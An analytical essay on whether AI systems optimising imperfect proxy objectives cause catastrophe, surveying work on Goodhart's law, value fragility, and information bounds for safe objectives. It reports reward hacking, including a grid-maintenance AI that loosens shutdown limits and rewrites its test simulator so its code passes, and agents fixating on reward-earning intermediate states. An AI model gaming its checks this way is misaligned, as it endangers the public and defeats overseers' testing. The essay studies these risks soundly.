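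Someone could object that Actual Balance assumes what it is supposed to prove, since little is left to derive once we grant that losing all of *k* would leave people worse off and that the system will take all of *k*. But it is useful because it turns an abstract condition on infinite sets into a question people can argue about with evidence, namely whether the objective omits even one thing whose complete loss nothing else would make up for. Neth supports the answer yes by appealing to Chesterton's fence, the maxim that you shouldn't remove a fence before you know why somebody put it there. The appeal is strongest where people have spent a long time getting the present arrangements right. In a town with cholera, by contrast, a system that pursued only clean water and tore up every park to lay pipes might well be an improvement.

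Neth defines two measures of the damage, because neither condition measures it. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best feasible state and the final state, and *actual proxy loss* is the gap between the starting state and the final state.

| Starting state | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss is also the most that people should give up, in units of true utility, to find out what they really want and maximise that instead. But a loss of 1.75 becomes about 0.012 under the sigmoid, even though the people and the state of the world are the same, so we can't infer from the size of the loss whether those people are alive.

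### Catastrophe as a threshold

Another way to avoid relying on unlimited losses is to bound the value of outcomes and set a threshold for catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) keep the true value of every outcome between −1 and 1. They define the *contemporary value* as the best result one can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the world or what people want, which they think of as the situation before anyone deploys an AI. Their other reference point, the *primordial value*, is the best result one can expect when a very capable system optimises an objective unrelated to what people want. They set a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic.

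Their example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before. If its score depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests, it can raise that score by loosening the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and rewriting the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at serious risk of a huge blackout.

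This answers Neth's complaint about floors, and the comparison with the present is sensible. But the definition allows the threshold to be as high as the current value, in which case any deterioration is a catastrophe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* likewise defines a proxy as catastrophic relative to a chosen level, η. A blackout can kill many people, but it can also end soon, when engineers restore the power. Marklund and colleagues themselves note that most of the reward hacking in earlier research was benign.

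In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish two results of pushing a measure too far. Under their *weak* Goodhart's law, doing so is useless for the real goal, and under the *strong* one it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how likely very large discrepancies are. The strong law covers even slight harm, so showing that it applies does not establish that the loss is catastrophic.

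### Four questions about each omitted attribute

Anyone deciding whether a fall in true utility amounts to a catastrophe has to look at the particular things the objective leaves out. For each one, it helps to ask whether people need it to live, how far this system can reduce it, whether anything can replace it, and whether people could get it back.

| Omitted attribute | Needed for life? | How low can this system push it? | Replaceable? | Recoverable? |
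|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on the department's papers | No | To zero | Partly, if other departments check them | Yes, by doing the checks later |
| Fish in the river | Only where people have no other food | To zero | As food, usually | Not if the species dies out |
| Drinking water downstream | Yes | To zero, unless the crops need the river | Yes, if there are wells | The river is, the dead aren't |
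| Breathable air | Yes | An irrigation system can't affect it | No | Depends on what changed it |

The fourth row shows that an objective can omit something vital without endangering it. For example, nearly every objective people have written omits the air we breathe.

Human survival depends on more conditions than it seems to, because people can live only within narrow ranges of temperature, pressure and chemistry. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) bases its Human Fragility Argument on this. It argues that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a system powerful enough to transform the planet, and impossible for people to stop, would probably bring about one of those states unless its makers worked to prevent it. It concedes that without a rigorous theory of global human safety, nobody can easily say how much risk a particular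 system poses. Counting possible states is also an unreliable way to predict what will happen, because an optimiser doesn't pick a state at random, and it starts from a planet where people are already alive. The argument does establish that a system with planetary reach could kill everyone in any one of many ways.

The relevant lower bound is seldom zero. If the towns downstream need three units of water a year and the river never has fewer than ten, because the crops depend on insects that need that much, nobody dies of thirst. If the system finds a better way to pollinate the crops without insects, the bound drops to zero, and the towns run short once the river falls below three units. Deciding whether the loss is catastrophic therefore requires comparing the level people need with the lowest level the system has both the means and a reason to reach. Neth allows that a lack of control over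 the world might also prevent a system from minimising everything its proxy omits, though he thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

Whether attributes can replace each other makes a large difference to the loss. When true utility is a sum, enough happiness can make up for having no beauty. Suppose instead that the attributes are food and water, and true utility is *x* times *y*, so that each is worthless without the other. With the same budget, the system still ends at (4.25, 0), but true utility there is 0. For people who began at (3, 3), true utility falls from 9 to 0. For those who began at (2, 2), who gained slightly when true utility was a sum, it falls from 4 to 0. Actual Balance now holds at both starting points, and the loss is total even though true utility has a floor. For attributes like these, the case for catastrophe is much stronger than any based on Theorem 2, and it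 doesn't require infinite sets. It does require that the system can take *all* the water and that people have no other source.

Whether a loss amounts to a catastrophe also depends on how long it lasts. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) grades a risk by its severity and its *scope*, meaning how many people it affects and for how many generations. An existential risk has to be crushing in severity and affect all, or almost all, future generations. Draining a river and killing everyone in one valley is as severe as possible for those people, but its scope is local. Bostrom adds that a collapsed civilisation might be rebuilt, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why recovery wouldn't happen. He quotes Derek Parfit, who thought that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everybody is far greater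 than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. A true utility that simply added up the living would assign 99 per cent of the loss to the first 99 per cent of deaths, whereas on Parfit's view most of the loss comes with the last 1 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three permanent outcomes from disasters that people recover from: extinction, irreversible collapse, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. They insist that each needs its own evidence. People live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so even a disaster that killed billions would need some further mechanism to reach the rest. If *p* is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three permanent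 outcomes once it has happened, then the probability of a permanent outcome by that route is

*p*(1 − *Q*).

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding the permanent outcomes afterwards is 95 per cent, the risk of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent outcome is 0.5 per cent. If the chance of avoiding them is only 50 per cent, that risk rises to 5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. The total risk also includes permanent outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, such as a gradual handover of decisions that people can't reverse.

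That last possibility means the inference can also fail in the other direction. A model might include only income, health and leisure as attributes, and a system might raise all three while taking over every important decision. The model's utility would rise even if people had permanently lost control over their future. Control therefore belongs on the list of attributes. It also affects whether other losses can be reversed, because people can refill a drained river only while they can still open the gates.

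## Estimating how much error an objective can contain

No objective that people write down or train into a machine will match true utility exactly, so to judge the argument, we need to know how close the match has to be. The omissions matter much less if a rough match is enough, but if the match must be perfect, any system powerful enough to pursue its objective to the end will probably ruin something. Some proofs seem to support the first view and others the second, but they don't contradict each other because they measure closeness in different ways.

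### Removing one value

Yudkowsky's "Value is Fragile" takes the pessimistic view that losing a single component of human value could make the future almost worthless. One of his examples is boredom, without which people might repeat a single experience for ever. Similarly, if nobody cared about contact with reality, people might spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If the objective had no term for consciousness, the universe might fill with apparent flourishing that nobody experiences.

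Yudkowsky did not think every component was this important. His *In Praise of Boredom* put sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list, though he called making such a list a fool's errand. He added that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just those few things. If so, a mind could differ from ours in many ways and still build a future we would think worth having.

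All these examples delete a whole component. *An even deeper atheism*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, cites AI researcher Katja Grace's point that they are rather specific ways of being "slightly different". The essay also quotes a broader claim by Yudkowsky that if an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness mutates, the value of what an AI makes from it falls off rapidly. This is plausible if the description is like computer code, where changing one character can turn a maximum into a minimum, though changing the ninth decimal place of a number in the same code might make no difference. The size of a change to the description is therefore a poor guide to how much the scores will change, and the system acts on the scores.

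Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument, which writers on AI safety call *extremal Goodhart*. A proxy objective and our true utility may agree about familiar states of the world, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the agreement may break down. If it breaks down completely, the highest possible proxy score is no evidence of true utility, and we should expect the state that achieves it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless to us. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the agreement breaks down.

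### One wrong score

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Winter Cross and three colleagues, formalises part of this problem. In its model, researchers train an agent until its objective passes a test of how closely it resembles true utility, then let the agent optimise. The paper calls an objective *catastrophic*, as a technical term, if every way of concentrating probability on its highest-scoring states eventually lowers expected true utility to that of the worst state.

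Suppose a kitchen can make 1,000 dishes, one of which is poisonous. People would score the poisonous dish 0 and every other dish below 1. A system chooses what to serve using an objective that matches people's scores for the other 999 dishes but gives the poisonous one a 1. Choosing at random would poison about one customer in a thousand, but the system always serves the highest-scoring dish, so it poisons every customer.

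The paper proves that this can happen in any finite world where people don't score all states equally and consider none of them perfect. A catastrophic objective can pass the test if, and only if, the test tolerates at least one wrongly scored state. In a world with a billion states, agreement on all but one of them isn't enough. The proof is essentially the kitchen example: copy true utility, then give the worst state the top score. (The paper illustrates it with a railway junction that has only four states, so that a single error covers a quarter of the world.)

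An objective can contain more error without being catastrophic if people consider some states perfect. Suppose 50 of the dishes deserve a score of 1, the poisonous one deserves a 0, and the rest fall in between. A catastrophic objective must be wrong about at least 51 dishes, because it has to raise the poisonous dish's score and lower the scores of all 50 perfect ones. A test that tolerated errors on 5 per cent of the menu would therefore rule it out.

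This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on the paper's strict definition of a catastrophic objective. If the objective moves the poisonous dish up to the top rank without moving the perfect ones down, 51 dishes tie for first place. The objective then doesn't count as catastrophic, because some optimisers would serve a perfect dish, but a system could still serve the poisonous one, depending on how it breaks ties.

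### A spike that tests can miss

A strict test helps even less in a continuous world. The paper treats a state as a point in a box with a fixed number of coordinates, which could be the positions of all the atoms in a room. True utility and the objective both vary continuously across the box, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. An objective passes the test if the probability that it differs from true utility by more than α at a randomly sampled state is below β. The paper proves that some catastrophic objective passes for any positive α and β, however small.

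For example, suppose a world has one coordinate, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. True utility equals *x*, so the worst state is *x* = 0. The test samples states uniformly, α is 0.1 and β is 1 per cent.

1. Copy true utility, but raise every score below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every score above 0.95 to 0.95. No score moves by more than 0.05, so the test ignores these changes.
2. At *x* = 0, add a spike 0.002 wide that rises to 1.
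3. At *x* = 0.5, add a dip 0.004 wide that falls to 0, so that the objective still uses the whole scale.

The objective disagrees with true utility by more than 0.1 only inside the spike and the dip. Together they cover 0.6 per cent of the line, so the objective passes. But it now reaches 1 only at *x* = 0, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser will end up there. A tester who tried 100 random states would miss the spike about 82 per cent of the time, and a narrower spike would be even harder to find.

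Testing the worst state directly doesn't help much. The test forces the objective to score that state about right, but a spike in the score right next to it can still send the system to a state that is almost as bad.

The paper calls its spiked objective "not particularly natural" and predicts that most natural objectives that pass a strict test will be well aligned. It proves that some objectives that pass are catastrophic, but doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce one. Such an estimate would require knowing how likely each objective is before the test. Assuming that training favours simple objectives doesn't settle these probabilities, because how simple an objective is depends on the language used to describe it. By choosing the language, one can make a particular objective as probable or improbable as one likes.

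Thin spikes are impossible if scores can't change too steeply. Suppose that neither the objective nor true utility can change by more than 0.02 when *x* moves by 0.01. A tester who checks every hundredth of the line needs 101 tests, and no state is more than 0.005 from a tested one. The disagreement at any state is then at most 0.02 more than the largest disagreement the tester found. But with ten coordinates, the same grid would need more than a hundred billion billion tests. True utility can also change more steeply than this limit allows, since people die if the oxygen in a room falls a little too far.

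### The wrong weights

An objective that includes everything people care about can still lead to a poor outcome if its weights are wrong. Such an objective, called a trade-off proxy, rises with every attribute, so a system that maximises it always ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that if the feasible set is bounded, every state on the frontier, including the one people like least, scores highest on some trade-off proxy.

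Its example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. The AI's objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy worse ones and serve more. At one end of this trade-off frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. An objective can select that point even if it always counts extra satisfaction as an improvement.

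To see how wrong the weights have to be, let *m* be meals and *q* satisfaction. Suppose *m*² + *q*² can be at most 100, neither *m* nor *q* can be negative, and true utility is *m* + *q*.

| Objective | Meals | Satisfaction | True utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *m* + *q* | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | none |
| 2*m* + *q* | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 | 5% |
| 10*m* + *q* | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 | 23% |
| *m* + *q*³/1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 29% |

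The last objective always rewards satisfaction, but the system provides none. Raising satisfaction from 0 to 1 adds only a thousandth of a point and uses resources that would otherwise provide 0.05 more meals.

In this restaurant, doubling the weight on meals reduces true utility by only 5 per cent, partly because the frontier is curved, so each extra meal requires giving up more satisfaction than the one before. On a straight frontier, a small change in the weights can move the system from one end to the other. Suppose that meals and satisfaction can add up to at most 10, and that true utility is the sum of their square roots. True utility is then highest with 5 of each. If the objective is 1.01*m* + *q*, the system chooses ten meals and no satisfaction, and people lose 29 per cent of true utility. The objective weights meals and satisfaction almost equally, as it should, but omits their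 diminishing returns.

A trade-off proxy rules out pure waste, so the restaurant won't end up with both no meals served and dissatisfied customers. According to the paper, such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has a rather unnatural shape, but the shapes on which no trade-off proxy does any damage are equally unnatural. Whether such a proxy could threaten human survival depends on whether the frontier contains states without people. It easily could, since many people care about both wilderness and human lives, and the state with the most wilderness may well have nobody in it.

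### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also go wrong by rewarding something that is useful only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If so, an assistant that treats them as something she enjoys will cook them more often, when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

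They show how much damage this mistake can do in a model with three states. An agent earns nothing in its ordinary state. To reach its goal, it must pass through an intermediate state, where it loses one point. It then collects a large reward and returns to the ordinary state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state as long as it likes. People want it to earn as much per turn as possible.

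Suppose the goal is worth 100, and each attempt to leave ordinary time succeeds with probability 1/50. A full cycle takes 52 turns on average (50 in ordinary time, one at the step and one at the goal) and earns 99 points, or about 1.9 per turn. Now suppose the objective mistakenly gives the step 5 points instead of −1. Under that objective, a full cycle earns 105 points, or about 2.0 per turn, while staying at the step earns 5 per turn. So the agent stays there for ever, and its true reward is −1 per turn, the lowest average possible in the model. Any credit above about 2 points would have the same effect.

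They prove that this holds even if the objective confuses means with ends only slightly, as long as the confusion doesn't shrink to zero, the goal is valuable enough and the agent can reach it only rarely enough. They also describe how a common way of training AI systems could cause this confusion. Developers show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and infer a reward from their answers. People often prefer the clip that ends in a promising position. The standard method assumes they judge only what happens within the clip, so it treats promising positions as good in themselves. In the example above, if people compared single moves this way, the method would eventually score the step at about 95 and the goal at about 98, with ordinary time at zero.

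Something similar happened in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues recount that an agent earlier researchers had trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps giving a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder the same short exercises, because a cured patient would earn it no more reward. They expect a well-intentioned company would notice and fix this, though another such problem might then appear.

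Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they think their definition of the confusion is probably too restrictive for real settings. They call the outcome "severe misalignment", which here means an average of −1 in a toy world. An agent that stays at a means would cause human extinction only if staying there were deadly to people, or if the agent had to take what people need in order to stay.

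### When a rough match is enough

Some objectives can be proved to be less fragile than these results suggest. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in every situation. Let *U* be a policy's expected true utility and *P* the score the objective gives it, measured on the same scale. Suppose *U* and *P* differ by at most ε for every policy the system could follow. Let *a* be the best policy for people and *b* the one the system chooses. Sienicki and Sienicki show in three steps that *b* is at most 2ε worse for people than *a*.

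1. *U*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*) + ε, because the objective underrates *a* by at most ε.
2. *P*(*a*) + ε ≤ *P*(*b*) + ε, because the system chose *b*, so no policy has a higher score.
3. *P*(*b*) + ε ≤ *U*(*b*) + 2ε, because the objective overrates *b* by at most ε.

So *U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*b*) + 2ε. If ε is 0.05 in the kitchen, a dish worth 0.80 and a dish worth 0.70 might both score 0.75. The system might then serve the worse dish and lose 0.10, which is the largest loss possible.

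The bound allows surprisingly large errors in the objective. For example, certain human extinction might score 0 and the best available policy 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the objective's score for every policy is then off by less than 0.45, the system won't choose a policy that makes extinction certain, though it might still choose a very risky one.

But the error has to stay below the limit for *every* policy. In the original kitchen, the average error was only 0.001, but the error on the poisonous dish was 1. So ε is 1, and a guarantee that people will lose no more than 2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. The spike has the same effect. In the three-state model, giving the step 5 points instead of −1 looks like a small mistake next to a goal worth 100. But it makes the objective overrate the policy of staying there by 6 points per turn, when the best policy earns only 1.9. An objective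 that omits boredom might give endlessly repeated bliss the maximum score. If Yudkowsky is right that such a future is worth almost nothing, the error spans nearly the whole scale, even if the missing part of the description is very short.

A low average error on test cases gives no such guarantee, because an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring options, and overrated options are more common among those than elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 dishes are equally good, and the objective makes an independent random error on each one, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average size of the errors is 0.04, but on average the top-scoring dish is overrated by about 0.16. This does no harm when the dishes are equally good, but if some of the overrated dishes were bad, the system would be more likely to pick one than a customer choosing at random would be.

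Sienicki and Sienicki add that the bound is only as good as the utility it uses. If that utility assigns only a minor loss to human extinction, an optimiser whose objective matches it perfectly could still choose extinction.

### Are learned values close enough?

Whether training produces errors like these is partly an empirical question, and optimists point out that machines already learn complicated concepts well. Grace gives the example of faces. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a face look right, and someone who tried might well leave out something important, yet image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces. She argues that machines might learn human values just as well, and that any small remaining differences need not be fatal.

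This is a good reply to the claim that a machine must get human values badly wrong because people can't write them down, but a weaker reply to extremal Goodhart. An image generator makes typical faces, whereas a program that searches for the image a face detector scores highest may find a pattern that nobody would recognise as a face. The analogy is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate good behaviour than about systems that maximise a learned score.

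Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, has argued that language models already represent human values well. If you ask a chatbot whether a restaurant should poison some of its customers to shorten the queue, it will answer no, and it also handles much less obvious cases sensibly. Barnett takes this as evidence against the old worry that specifying what people value would be extraordinarily hard.

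The usual reply is that knowing people's values is different from pursuing them. A con artist, for example, may understand his victims' values very well. That is true, but much of Barnett's point still holds. If a model judges outcomes well enough, developers could try to use its judgement as the objective instead of writing down true utility themselves. They would still have to get a system to pursue that objective. They would also need the model's judgement to stay reliable on plans that a powerful optimiser had found *because* the model approved of them, and good answers to ordinary questions are only weak evidence that it would.

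### Would other people's values pass the test?

Carlsmith asks whether the fragility claim proves too much, because humans also differ from one another in their values. If optimising hard for slightly wrong values leaves the future worthless, most people would ruin the future by one another's standards. Some of his friends approve of endlessly repeated bliss or of life in an experience machine, and by Yudkowsky's standards they would apparently be as bad as paperclip maximisers.

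Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who observed that moral systems mostly agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity or stealing from the poor, but disagree at the extremes. One version of utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Taken far enough, the argument would imply that you can't safely trust even your future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change your values slightly.

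Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the reply that people's values would converge if they thought about them for long enough, which he calls a strong and convenient hypothesis. His own view is milder than the fragility claim, since he thinks a great many humans with that much power would bring about a far better outcome than paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live.

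He is probably right about survival. Most human moralities give some weight to people who are already alive, even if their followers would disagree bitterly about what to do with distant galaxies. Value could therefore be fragile enough that the wrong optimiser would waste most of what the future could have been, but not so fragile that everyone dies. An AI whose values differed from ours only as much as people's values differ from one another's might disappoint nearly everybody without killing anyone. Carlsmith grants that people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which AI systems lack, so an AI's values could easily be further from ours. But he also points out that nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to keep the argument from applying to humans too.

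## Checking how capability changes the available trades

An objective that ranks a disaster first does no harm in a system that can't cause it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* illustrates this with two trains approaching a junction, where an AI sets two switches. If both trains go straight, people score the result 0.9. Turning only the second train causes a delay and scores 0.7, and turning only the first scores 0.4. If both turn, they crash, and the score is 0. The AI's objective matches people's scores for the first three settings but gives the crash a 1.

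Now suppose the AI has to work through an interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes. The AI then cannot choose the crash setting. It agrees with people about all the options it has left, and the better it gets at its job, the more reliably both trains go straight. At least three changes could end this agreement, and people tend to call all of them "more capability".

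- *A larger feasible set.* The railway gives the AI control of the interlocking itself, so it can now make both trains turn. New technology can have the same effect as new access.
- *A stronger search.* The AI gets better at picking the highest-scoring setting from those it has.
- *Less need for consent.* A signaller used to confirm each setting, and the railway now lets the AI act without her.

The signaller can provide a lot of protection. If she refuses 99 of every 100 requests to crash the trains, and sends both trains straight on when she refuses, the expected score is 0.89 even if the AI asks for a crash every time. That is almost as good as if the AI's objective were right. But over a hundred pairs of trains, she has a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one crash through. In practice she would probably do better, because somebody would switch the AI off after two or three such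 requests. This protection disappears if the AI can predict which requests she will miss, or can act without her approval.

A larger feasible set can leave people better off even when the objective omits things they value. In the earlier content platform example, the squares of four attributes could add up to at most 100, and a system that ignored diversity and well-being ended with a true utility of 14.14. If better technology raises the limit to 400, the same system still drives both omitted attributes to zero, but true utility ends at 28.28. That is more than the 20 people could have had at best under the old limit, although the best possible utility is now 40 and the shortfall from it has doubled.

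This works only because revenue and engagement can make up for the rest, and they couldn't make up for a lack of breathable air. It also matters whether a new capability adds resources or lowers a floor. An artificial pollinator would lower a floor in the river basin, because the system would no longer have any reason to leave water for the insects.

### Searching harder

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* defines optimisation power so that it affects only the search. A number *k* measures this power, while the set of possible states stays fixed. One system that fits the definition is the *Boltzmann optimiser*, which brings about state *x* with probability

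*p*(*x*)*e*^(*k g*(*x*)) / Σ *p*(*y*)*e*^(*k g*(*y*)),

where *p* is the probability before any optimisation, *g* is the system's objective, and the sum runs over every state *y*. When *k* is zero, nothing changes. As *k* grows, high-scoring states crowd out the others.

The paper gives this formula and the railway scores but doesn't combine them. The figures below combine them, assuming all four settings are equally likely at the start. The last column shows what would happen if the objective scored the crash correctly.

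| Power *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | The same, with a correct objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 43% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 | 0.90 |

With the wrong objective, a weak optimiser does about as well as chance, and a strong one nearly always crashes the trains. The error in the objective and the available settings are the same in every row.

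In this version, more power makes things worse from the start, so a railway that increased it gradually would soon notice. The pattern changes if the crash has only a one-in-a-million chance before optimisation and the other three settings are equally likely. Expected human value then rises from 0.67 at zero power to 0.87 at a power of 10 and 0.90 at 50, so anyone who tested the system up to that point would see only improvement. It is still 0.84 at 100, but falls to 0.08 by 150. Each extra unit of power multiplies the odds of a crash, relative to going straight, by about 1.1. Because the crash starts out more than 300,000 times less likely than going straight, it takes about 127 units for the two to become equally likely.

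We shouldn't read too much into the value of *k* at which the fall comes, because *k* has no natural unit and nobody knows what value a real AI would have. The Boltzmann formula is also only one way of optimising. Another optimiser that meets the paper's definition jumps straight to a highest-scoring state as soon as *k* is above zero. All of them end at the crash, but by different routes, and the model doesn't include people who might cut the power on the way.

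### How much information a safe objective needs

The railway's designers could fix their objective by correcting one score, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund and colleagues argue that a complicated world would require far too many corrections. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system produced them. These are attractive because a designer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as developers do when they train a system to imitate people.

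The argument starts by comparing a robot that has an uninformed *policy* with one that has an uninformed *objective*. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by a neural network with random settings. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that perfectly understands the world and maximises the output of a random neural network that scores camera images. It would do everything in its power to produce the highest-scoring images, and the world that produced them might look nothing like ours. Designers can get the first robot's harmless result without telling it anything about what people want. When a very capable system optimises an objective, they may have to tell it a great deal about what people want just to get a result as good as that.

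How much depends on *attainability*. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a system that knew its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, *v* the safety threshold, and *q* a baseline slightly above what an uninformed objective achieves. (The exact baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the result.) Theorem 1 is that any objective whose expected result reaches the threshold must carry at least

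(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information about true utility.

They explain the result with a simplified case in which every outcome is either good or bad. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is good, and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which.
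2. The system will find out which group it is, and choose the outcome in that group that its objective scores highest.
3. To get a good result half the time, the designers need an objective that puts a good outcome at the top of about half the groups. By luck alone it would manage this in only one group in a hundred.
4. Improving on luck by that much takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Since the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, the bits for different groups add up.

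With *v* = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* at one in a million, the total is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is less than the text of an ordinary novel. If developers collected it by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer, they would need at least 2.3 million answers, since each answer carries at most one bit. This would be expensive but possible. If *p* is one in a trillion, the total is about 2.3 trillion bits, which would fit on a large hard drive but would take nearly 300 answers from every person alive.

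The bound depends almost entirely on attainability, and falls as attainability rises. A genie that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have an attainability of 1, and the bound would be 2.3 bits, because its master would need to name only one good outcome. The danger in this theorem comes from a system that searches well among options its designers couldn't foresee. Enabling the system to bring about more outcomes doesn't by itself raise the bound, and may lower it.

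If an outcome is a complete history, its attainability must realistically be tiny. For example, if the history includes the results of 20 coin tosses that the system can't influence, no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, and with 40 tosses the limit is below one in a trillion. In Marklund and colleagues' example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid, the outcome includes every future request, sensor reading and log entry. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency might have to list millions or billions of them.

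The designers only have to pick out a safe outcome, so the estimate of terabytes, which is what it might take to describe an outcome in full, seems too pessimistic. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long the logs are.

The more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes outcomes' values are independent. Learning that people like one outcome then gives no information about whether they would like another that differs only in a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent. The bound then depends on the attainability of a whole group.

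Suppose people care whether the grid works but not about the 40 coin tosses. Every outcome with a working grid can then go into one group. If the system could reach that group nine times out of ten, and the other numbers stayed the same, the bound would fall from trillions of bits to fewer than three.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps so much, because they think similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. They show that if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable, and each policy leads to one definite outcome, the group is no more attainable than its members. But the coin tosses break this assumption. Once the coins have landed, only one sequence in a trillion is still possible, and the system needs only one member of the group to be reachable. Much of what makes real histories unpredictable is also detail that people don't care about, such as the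 exact wording of next Tuesday's error messages.

It doesn't follow that three bits are enough. A system can find ways to keep the lights on that people would hate, such as cutting off a hospital whose faulty equipment keeps tripping the supply. Each of these ways splits what seemed to be a single group, "the grid works", and a stronger search finds more of them. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch an objective once they know about a particular failure, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. Whether that's true depends on how far one lesson about people's values applies to cases nobody has thought of, and the theorem's answer to this is mostly assumed.

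Two other assumptions favour the pessimist. The first is that knowing which outcomes are possible gives no clue about which are good. In our world, the present state is both possible and much better than a random one, so an objective that favours outcomes close to the present starts with an advantage. The second is that the designers fix the objective once, before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system that kept asking people about doubtful cases would need less information at the start. They also prove that a system with suitably limited capability can improve on the present using very little information.

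### How large the errors get

The mistakes a stronger search will find depend partly on how often very large errors occur, as Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explained in their 2023 essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. We can't identify those mistakes by counting bits. Suppose a system has many plans to choose from. Each has a true quality *V*, but the system sees only a score, *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error unrelated to *V*. The system keeps only plans that score above a threshold. As it raises the threshold, does the quality of the plans it keeps go up?

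If *X* follows a bell curve, the answer is yes. The larger a value on a bell curve is, the faster the probability of exceeding it falls. A plan that is at least four standard deviations above the average has less than a 1 per cent chance of being at least five above it. A score of 10 is therefore much more likely to combine a quality of about 5 with an error of about 5 than an ordinary quality with an error of 10. An error with this kind of distribution is called *light-tailed*. The probability of a *heavy-tailed* error falls more slowly than any exponential, so one huge error is more likely than two fairly large numbers occurring together.

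A numerical example shows the difference. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the light-tailed case, the error follows the same curve. In the heavy-tailed case, the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any higher level *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

| The system keeps plans scoring at least | Average true quality, light-tailed error | Average true quality, heavy-tailed error |
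|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With light-tailed error, half of every improvement in the score is real. With heavy-tailed error, mild selection helps, but by the last row the selected plan is about as good as one picked at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, as selection gets stronger, the average quality of the selected plans returns to the average for all plans if the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

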